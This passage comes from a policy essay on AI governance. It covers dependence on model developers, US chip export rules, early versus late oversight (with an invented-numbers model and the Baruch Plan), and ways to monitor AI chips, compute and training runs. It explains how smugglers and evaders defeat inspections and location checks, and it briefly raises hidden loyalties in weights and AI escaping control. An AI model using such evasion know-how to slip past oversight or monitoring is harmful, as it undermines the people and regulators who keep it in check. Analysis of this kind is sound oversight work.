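| Who can cut it off? | The developer, the host, or a government with power over either | The cloud company or its government, though the user can take the weights elsewhere | Nobody from a distance, though the chips will need repairs and eventually replacement |
| Who supplies the next version? | The developer | The model's developer, if it continues to publish weights | The model's developer, if it continues to publish weights, and a chip seller if the new model needs more hardware |

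A hospital that rents a closed model may find that the developer has replaced it with a version that summarises patients' records differently. If the hospital instead runs an open-weight model on rented chips, it can keep the version it has tested and move it to another cloud company after a dispute. Moving will not help if one government can give orders to every company with suitable chips. If the hospital owns its chips, it depends on nobody for the daily use of the model it already has, but it may still fail to notice a hidden loyalty in the weights.

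Even if the hospital owns its chips, it still depends on the developer's choice about the next version. This hardly matters for some work, since an old model will summarise records as well in five years as it does today. It matters more to a bank's security team, because attackers will move on to newer models. The supplier of new versions therefore has the most power over people who use AI against others or must defend against those who do.

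The best open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone who wants the newest capabilities without renting a closed model now depends largely on a few companies in China, and those companies need chips.

### The American rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese developer could use American chips that it was not allowed to import. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May guidance confirming that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But the subsidiary could still rent the same kind of chip in someone else's data centre outside China.

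A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule makes an exception for customers with American headquarters. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips.

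This is the chokepoint effect applied to the second user in the table. The panopticon effect had come first, in a January rule on the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The rule required licence applicants to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The United States had rarely used internet companies to exclude others, but it has both the legal tools and the will to do so with computing power.

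Moonshot, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies it now releases a model about every six months, so its newest downloadable model is three months old on average. With only one release a year, the average age would be six months. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier at release as before, users would be another three months behind on average.

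This is Moonshot's own worst-case forecast, and the company has an interest in how governments see the rule. The government may also grant some licences. Chinese developers could turn to chips made in China, as Farrell and Newman's account of ZTE suggests, but it is unclear how soon these could replace what Moonshot rents.

The rule does not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people already run on their own chips. But it can delay the next version for everyone, including American companies that use Moonshot's models. Even after a model has spread, then, another country can still limit its developer's future models, at least while the developer depends on chips which that country can withhold.

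### Personal agents as a new gateway

Control may also move closer to the ordinary user. Since mid-2026, all the major American developers have released personal agents, AI systems that can shop, book travel and handle messages for their users. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that a few of these agents will become the gateway through which people reach everything else. The company behind such an agent could see what its customers buy, read and write. It could also charge shops high commissions, favour its advertisers or leave out a seller.

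A better or cheaper model from a rival might not change this, because an agent also needs access to a person's mail, calendar, documents and payments. Colville counts 29 Google products around the Gemini assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, many of which steer people towards the same company's other services. A user could run an excellent open-weight model at home and still be unable to book a flight with it as easily as with the agent that came with the phone.

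Colville helped write a report on this danger for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Most of the harms he lists have not happened yet, and he agrees that they are less likely if people can easily switch agents. Several large companies are competing for customers, and none has won. But the encryption case makes his fear more plausible, because people who could encrypt everything for free still gave their data to a few convenient services.

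### When the theories disagree

A country might put a rented American model into every bank, hospital and tax office. Ding's theory implies that it will gain more than a country that invents a better model but hardly uses it. Farrell and Newman's theory implies that it has given the developer and the US government a powerful means of pressuring it. Horowitz would expect both the benefit and the dependence to be small if the offices have not reorganised their work.

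Whether the gain outweighs the danger depends on how quickly the country could find a substitute. Suppose the model raises national output by 6%, and that after a cut-off it takes three months to install an equally good open-weight model. The country would lose three months of the benefit, or about 1.5% of a year's output. The loss could be much larger if offices have dismissed the people who used to do the work, because output would then fall below its original level. Open-weight models make wide adoption safer, but only for users who keep the staff, chips and skills to switch to them.

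American allies already face a version of this choice. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises an article in which Emanuele Rossi warns that alliances increasingly rely on AI that private companies own and a single government can restrict. Allies cannot easily predict whether they will have access when they need it. Building their own frontier models would be very expensive, and the best models they could run independently come from China.

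Rossi also warns that rivals may catch up with the leading country's model before its armed forces can use it in a war. If open-weight models follow the frontier by about six months and an army needs two years to reorganise around a new capability, its rivals will have had an equivalent model for a year and a half by the time it is ready. Any advantage would then come from reorganising first, as it did for the American and Japanese navies, and the country that built the model might not be the first to do so.

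## Acting early or waiting

After a model has spread, governments can still restrict chips and future versions, but they cannot recall the copies people already have. This is a reason to act early, which is the conclusion of the fourth step in the case for oversight. But governments know least about a technology when it is easiest to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996) explains one of his examples, the car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have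 been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Later generations could see the harm but had great trouble changing anything.

Collingridge called the main cause entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point to other causes in his work. Competitors concentrate on improving the leading design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts with a stake in that design deflect criticism. Large installations with long lead times are slow and costly to correct. Much of this applies to AI, because frontier developers compete to improve broadly similar models and build enormous data centres to do it.

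Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they could discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He didn't think better forecasting would help. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth buying. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. But Croy also points out that people are rarely completely ignorant about a technology and learn about it gradually, so they can include some easily corrected options among those they pursue and choose between them as they learn more.

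Societies have controlled technological risks better than a strict reading of Collingridge's dilemma implies. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety problems and finds that control often came late but did come. Rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the strongest example of his dilemma, but Parson counts the operation of civilian reactors, though not the disposal of their waste, as a success. The risks were hard to calculate, but a few competent organisations ran the plants, and almost everyone agreed that strict precautions were needed.

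Parson expects more trouble with technologies that have vague boundaries and many uses, and he names AI as one of them. Frontier development resembles nuclear power in that a few organisations do it at a few large sites, but the use of downloaded models isn't concentrated in this way.

### Why AI may become harder to correct

The release of weights provides the clearest evidence that a government can act too late. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled both for every customer within hours. A similar order could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 from the people who had downloaded it. Releasing weights ends this control all at once, but only over the released model. Each new capability has its own early period, so a government that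 acts too late for one model may still be in time for the next.

Dependence builds up more slowly. Most American employees still don't use AI daily, so most workplaces could probably manage without it. There is good evidence that use is growing, but little so far that dependence has stopped a government from acting, and it did not stop the order to Anthropic. The same order would do far more damage if hospitals and tax offices had replaced staff with AI, and officials would then be more reluctant to give it.

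Developers may also gain political influence as they grow. Parson describes how people with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct efforts to control it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She also cites research on the older debate over online privacy. At more than fifteen hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, industry executives presented privacy as an individual choice, and the federal regulator often adopted the industry's practices in its own guidance.

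This evidence supports acting early less strongly than it seems to. The AI industry already dominated the discussion at the start, so early rules would not escape its influence. The leading developers' revenue has since grown several-fold a year, which gives them more to spend on lobbying but has also attracted more opponents. A serious accident could turn public opinion against them and make late oversight easier for a time. The chance of correcting a mistake therefore need not fall steadily.

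### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that chance. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that AI will turn out to pose a serious threat with probability p, and that the threat does 100 units of harm unless oversight prevents it. Oversight costs 3 units. A government that acts early pays this cost whether or not the threat appears, and its oversight prevents the harm with a chance of 0.6. A government that waits pays only if the threat appears, but by then its chance of preventing the harm is 0.2. The expected losses are:

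Acting early: 3 + p × 0.4 × 100 = 3 + 40p

Waiting: p × (3 + 0.8 × 100) = 83p

The two expected losses are equal when 43p = 3, or when p is about 7%. If the threat is more likely than that, acting early is better. At 20%, for example, the expected loss is 11 units from acting early and 16.6 from waiting. At 2%, it is 3.8 from acting early and 1.7 from waiting.

If late oversight had the same 0.6 chance of working as early oversight, waiting would have an expected loss of 43p. This is less than the 3 + 40p expected from acting early, unless the threat is certain. The government would then have no reason to pay for oversight before it knew it needed any.

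More generally, if oversight costs C, the harm is H, and the chances of success are e for early oversight and l for late oversight, acting early is better when p exceeds

C / (C + H(e − l))

If the cost and harm are fixed, the case for early oversight depends only on how much more likely late oversight is to fail. Early oversight could be quite likely to fail and still be worthwhile if late oversight would be much more likely to fail.

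The table shows how the threshold changes when the chance of correction falls faster or slower. That chance starts at 0.6 and falls by the same amount each year until the threat becomes clear and a government that has waited acts.

| Years until the threat becomes clear | Threshold if the chance falls by 0.02 a year | Threshold if the chance falls by 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
| 2 | 43% | 13% |
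| 4 | 27% | 7% |

Two officials might agree that there is a 15% probability of a threat that would become clear in four years, and agree on the drawbacks of oversight and how much harm it could prevent. If one thinks the chance of correcting the problem falls slowly over time and the other thinks it falls fast, the first should wait and the second should act now. Much of the dispute over early oversight is about how fast this chance falls, even when the participants appear to be arguing about how dangerous AI is.

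### The Baruch Plan

Acting early helps only if early oversight has a reasonable chance of working. The United States tried to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1946, when no other country had them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about later technologies.

In 1946, the American Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, which makes a nuclear explosion possible. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the report concluded that inspection would not be enough. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told its Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June (Williams, 2005).

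Baruch had added set penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape them. The original report had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. On 30 December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report from the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

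The veto was probably not the only obstacle to the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually disarm. Boudreaux concludes, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Zaidi and Dafoe found that radical plans for control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

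The plan failed even though it came less than a year after the first atomic bombs, which counts against the episode's occasional use as a warning that the opportunity for control passes quickly. If Gromyko was right, there was never an opportunity, and the chance of early success in the model was close to zero. His account is one participant's recollection, so it can't settle whether a more generous offer would have worked.

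Later control was still possible after this failure. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the International Atomic Energy Agency began work on weaker, partial measures in 1957. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that enforcing these limits has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That fits Collingridge's description of late control as costly and slow.

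The comparison also has limits. Baruch needed the consent of a rival state, whereas the American government can compel companies on its own territory, so his failure is better evidence about the prospects for a treaty between the United States and China than for a law on American developers. By then, the destruction of two cities had also shown everyone what the bomb could do. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration before governments have to decide.

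### The case against early restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology*. They support some regulation, but they think that AI's risks are very hard to identify before people use it and that laws written too soon can lock in the wrong categories. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one system decides claims and another only reads scanned forms. A law might also make the developer of a general model responsible for risks that the developer cannot foresee, in every setting where customers use the model.

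If such mistakes reduced the chance that early oversight works from 0.6 to 0.3, the model's threshold would rise from 7% to 23%. Late rules might then be better, because the people writing them would know what they were trying to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to putting any value on p. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Catastrophic AI risks have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If those judgements range from 0.1% to 10%, the model used here supports waiting at some values of p and acting early at others. This is a good reason not to use it to set policy, but it can still show which assumptions make one choice better than the other.

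People also lose benefits while a restriction is in force. American export controls held back encryption in the 1990s, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and colleagues give the current example of self-driving cars, which meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. Nobody can reliably measure such losses in advance. If they raised the cost of early oversight in the model from 3 units to 30, and the cost of late oversight stayed at 3, the threshold would be about 70%.

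Some objections concern freedom as much as cost. Restricting what companies can release affects everyone who would have used the product, though only a few would have misused it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their later essay, they worry that each restriction will lead to another. Open-weight models follow the frontier within months, so a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would have to control open releases, then access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

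Restrictions can also leave society fragile. If most applications rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one model affects every application built on it, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on keeping a capability secret may have no other defence ready if someone leaks the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Better cyber defences help against an attack whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Precedents include programs that find software flaws faster than any person. These have been freely available for years, and defenders made them a standard part of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough, and recall that in the early days of the internet 15-year-olds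 could bring down leading shopping sites.

### Using the lag to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government can watch the few developers able to train the best models. But as any fixed capability gets cheaper to reproduce, the number of people to watch keeps growing.

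Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would need to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise expect controlling the development and spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urge societies to adapt.

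Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. If researchers foresee it a year before any model has it, and open-weight models match it six months after the first model does, defenders have 18 months. They could use the time to help power companies prepare for new kinds of attack, build the latest models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer, and so would a limited delay before open release, which Toner supports.

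Toner acknowledges that eighteen months may be too short to replace the computer systems of every hospital and water company, and that several threats could arrive together. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very fast. She also says her argument does not apply to the frontier or to the danger that AI systems escape human control.

That doesn't address most of the worry about concentrated power. During the buffer, only a few people have the capability. Extending the buffer gives defenders more time, but it also prolongs those few people's exclusive access. Someone could accept everything Toner says about misuse and still want early oversight of frontier developers.

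Narayanan and Kapoor address concentrated power partly by encouraging competition and open releases. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI system harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government can't recall weights that a developer has already published. By contrast, the American government was able to reverse its mistake on encryption controls. It eventually dropped most of them, though this took years and the controls did real harm in the meantime.

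The speed of past change may also be a poor guide to future change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Even after a slow start, the chance of correcting mistakes could fall suddenly, for instance if AI took over most AI research.

Resilience is a form of early action, because people have to build defences before an attack. It also needs many more participants than a rule for five developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has neglected resilience and has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame years of accumulated procedure and too many opportunities to block decisions. Governments that reject restrictions in favour of resilience could end up with neither if they can't overcome these problems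 in time.

### First steps that are cheap to reverse

Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, which suggests starting with reporting requirements. A government could require frontier developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. If the reports proved useless, the legislature could repeal the requirement, and developers would have lost some staff time but no products. Reports would also reduce the ignorance that makes early rules risky, and defenders could learn from them which capabilities they need to prepare for.

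Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection among their "no regret" policies, which help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports similar agreement with people who expect far faster progress. Both camps support transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI.

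The model can include such a step, again with invented numbers. Suppose a reporting duty adds 0.5 units of loss now, and the information raises the chance that late oversight succeeds from 0.2 to 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.5 + p × (3 + 60), or 0.5 + 63p. The reporting duty is better than waiting without it if p is above 2.5%, and better than full early oversight if p is below about 11%. At 7%, where the original two choices each have an expected loss of about 5.8 units, the reporting duty reduces it to 4.9.

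Reporting helps only by raising the chance of success later. If the agency receiving the reports has no power to act on them, that chance stays at 0.2 and the duty only adds to the cost. Reporting is therefore a good substitute for early restrictions only if somebody can impose restrictions quickly when the reports show they are needed.

Dario Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and using the evidence they produce to write binding rules later. He warns that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* agrees that laws are hard to undo, but replies that this sequence is dangerously slow by his own estimate, which put powerful AI one or two years away. A legislature could easily spend that long collecting reports and debating what to do about them.

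Parson proposes adopting controls before the evidence is complete, but designing them so that regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn. He would give expert agencies more authority to make these changes, and accepts that this would shift some power away from elected bodies. For AI, a legislature could keep more of that power by deciding in advance which findings would trigger stricter duties, such as evidence that a model can carry out a major cyberattack without help. It could also make those duties expire on a set date unless it renewed them. Regulators could then act within weeks of a worrying report, and a mistaken rule would lapse without having to be repealed.

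## What can be monitored, from chips to use

A rule that tightens when AI becomes dangerous works only if somebody notices the danger in time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should start by monitoring hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and engineers can count the operations chips perform.

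Sastry and colleagues described four ways for governments to monitor more: estimates from public information, compulsory reports from cloud companies and developers, an international register of chips, and methods of checking what chips are doing without exposing customers' data. By late 2026 researchers were regularly making such estimates, but the other three approaches existed only in part or as proposals. Most of the information is already recorded, but by a different party at each stage between the chip factory and the user.

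| Stage | What there is to see | Who already has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Chip making and sale | Numbers produced, buyers, shipments | Factories, chip designers, server builders, distributors, customs offices |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use, numbers of chips | Owners and power companies |
| Cloud rental | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Cloud companies |
| Training and internal use | Operations used, test results, what staff do with unreleased models | The developer |
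| Publication of weights | The model itself | Everybody |
| Use by customers | Accounts, requests and answers | The developer of a closed model, or whoever hosts an open-weight one |

### From the factory to the buyer

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. According to *The Closing Window*, a few plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and they depend on similarly few suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. A government could learn how many new chips exist by asking a handful of companies.

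Chips become harder to track after resale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from one of the many small resellers that a few large distributors supply. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that American law doesn't hold Nvidia responsible for what happens after a resale unless Nvidia knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Exporters must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant. But smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies, so Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate skill.

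Outside investigators have found signs of chip diversion in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, points to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents.

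CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests requiring companies to notify the US export office, BIS, of every export, re-export and change of ownership. This would help with honest resellers and make lying riskier for others. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers, as Crouse (2025) reports in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*. Trackers can help build a case against a particular suspect, but they aren't practical for following millions of chips.

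### Checking a chip's location

A more systematic check times how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that lets them prove their identity, and the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so an answer from there takes at least 25 milliseconds.

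Ordinary internet connections are slower than this physical limit, so a practical check has to allow for the difference. If the check accepted any answer within 40 milliseconds, a smuggler in Shenzhen with a fast private line could pass. More servers near the declared sites would permit a stricter time limit. An attacker who took over one of the servers could also falsify its measurements. The check works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't show that a chip has disappeared from a warehouse.

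IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* was an early proposal for location checks as a way to find missing chips and decide where to send investigators. The checks would be cheap for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the most feasible approach is to use timing checks and follow up leads with physical inspections. CSET expects timing checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks their shortcomings have received too little attention. It would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. CSET would also have an independent company run the servers, since a chip seller might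 not want to discover its own customers' violations.

Congress is considering whether to require something of this kind. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but periodic audits would count as such a mechanism. In November the bill was still under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill.

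The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia's own plans are stronger evidence. Avellar and Grunewald report that the company has confirmed it is developing location software that works by timing signals.

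Inspectors can visit a data centre and read the serial numbers, but they can still be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to the indictment, those involved had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check that the machines run.

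Another method is to require a buyer to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two. This would barely disrupt the buyer's work, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A small number of requests can also expose a large diversion. If a tenth of a buyer's chips are missing, a random request for 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one missing chip.

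### What outsiders can work out

Large data centres are hard to hide, and many of their owners must publish information for investors. Epoch AI, whose figures on chip ownership appeared earlier, combines such information without legal power to demand more.

Epoch AI first uses Nvidia's revenue and typical chip prices to estimate how many chips the company sold. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each bought. Epoch AI then compares the analysts' estimates with the customers' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11%. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's rapidly growing budget. This seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%.

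When a company doesn't report how many AI chips it has added, analysts can estimate the number from its power capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024. That works out at 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and other equipment. For 2025 the company reported only its power capacity, which grew from 360 to 850 megawatts. The newer chips draw more power, so Epoch AI estimated that the extra 490 megawatts supplied about 247,000 of them, at roughly 2,000 watts each. It estimated CoreWeave's whole working fleet at the end of 2025 at 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

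Epoch AI checked this result in two ways. At typical rental prices, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The second check used the ratio of chips to power at a large OpenAI data centre and gave 734,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 6% below the main estimate but outside the interval, so the interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

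Estimates are much less precise for owners who hide their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled chips, but Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware into mainland China in 2024 and 2025.

### What cloud companies know

A cloud company has to record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to send a bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and counts these records among those governments could use immediately.

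Cloud companies' records of chip use are detailed enough to reveal a large training run. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A cloud company could alert a regulator when a customer had used a tenth of those chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data.

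The company would also have to know who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed checks modelled on those used by banks. Cloud companies would verify the identities of their largest customers and those customers' real owners, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. The American rule on remote access to chips now gives exporters a reason to ask similar questions, though Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use.

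A customer could avoid attention by renting from ten companies under ten names, unless someone compared the companies' records. Rental records also don't cover developers that own their chips, such as Google and Meta. Software can identify AI training from how the work uses power, networks and memory. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95% for customers who were not trying to disguise their work, but nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are.

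### Compute thresholds

Training compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the finished model. For language models, a common estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active ones. Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

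A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

or about 10^26 operations. This is ten times the line of 10^25 above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The same capability needs less compute every year. If the amount falls threefold a year, which is at the low end of published estimates, a model that matches this one will need 10^26/3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, after three years. It will then be well below the EU's line. The crossing comes after

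ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1 years

With a tenfold yearly fall it comes after one year, and with a sixtyfold fall after about seven months.

A fixed compute threshold still catches the most capable new models as long as their developers keep using more compute, but it also catches more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator could end up with a long list of large models and still miss small ones that can do what frontier models did two years earlier.

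Moving the threshold solves only one of these problems at a time. To keep covering the same capability, the EU would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years and supervise many more developers. Raising it to 10^26 would leave fewer developers to supervise, but older capabilities would no longer be covered. The higher threshold would suit a government that mainly fears concentrated power, since it would still cover the leading developers. It would do little against misuse, because a criminal may not need the newest model.

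The formula also counts only one training run on a fixed body of text. It leaves out the operations used to produce a stronger model's answers for distillation, and the extra computing time that can improve a finished model's answers. Specialised biological models may be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute. Regulators also generally have to trust the developer's figure. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to check it.

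Governments could use other triggers instead, such as what a model can do in tests or how large its developer is.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, if the developer reports its plans | The largest new models | Small, efficient, distilled or specialised models |
| Tested capability | After training, once someone has run the tests | Dangerous models of any size | Skills that the testers fail to bring out, and models that nobody submits |
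| Company size, by revenue or research spending | From the company's accounts | A large developer's whole work, including unreleased models | Small developers with dangerous models |

Tested capability is closest to what regulators care about, but they can't test every model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute mainly as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. Company size could serve the same purpose, and falling training costs wouldn't make it less useful as quickly. Neither filter would find a small group that had adapted an open-weight model for biological weapons, so regulators would also need to test some models below both thresholds.

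### Training and use inside the developer

An inspector might be able to detect a secret training run from outside the computers. Training repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This causes a regular ripple in the whole data centre's power use, which an inspector could measure with a meter that the operator doesn't control.

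In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham published some that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Using simulated readings, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An inspector who judged each five-minute period separately would still get about three false alarms a day from an innocent site, so a real system would have to combine readings over a longer time.

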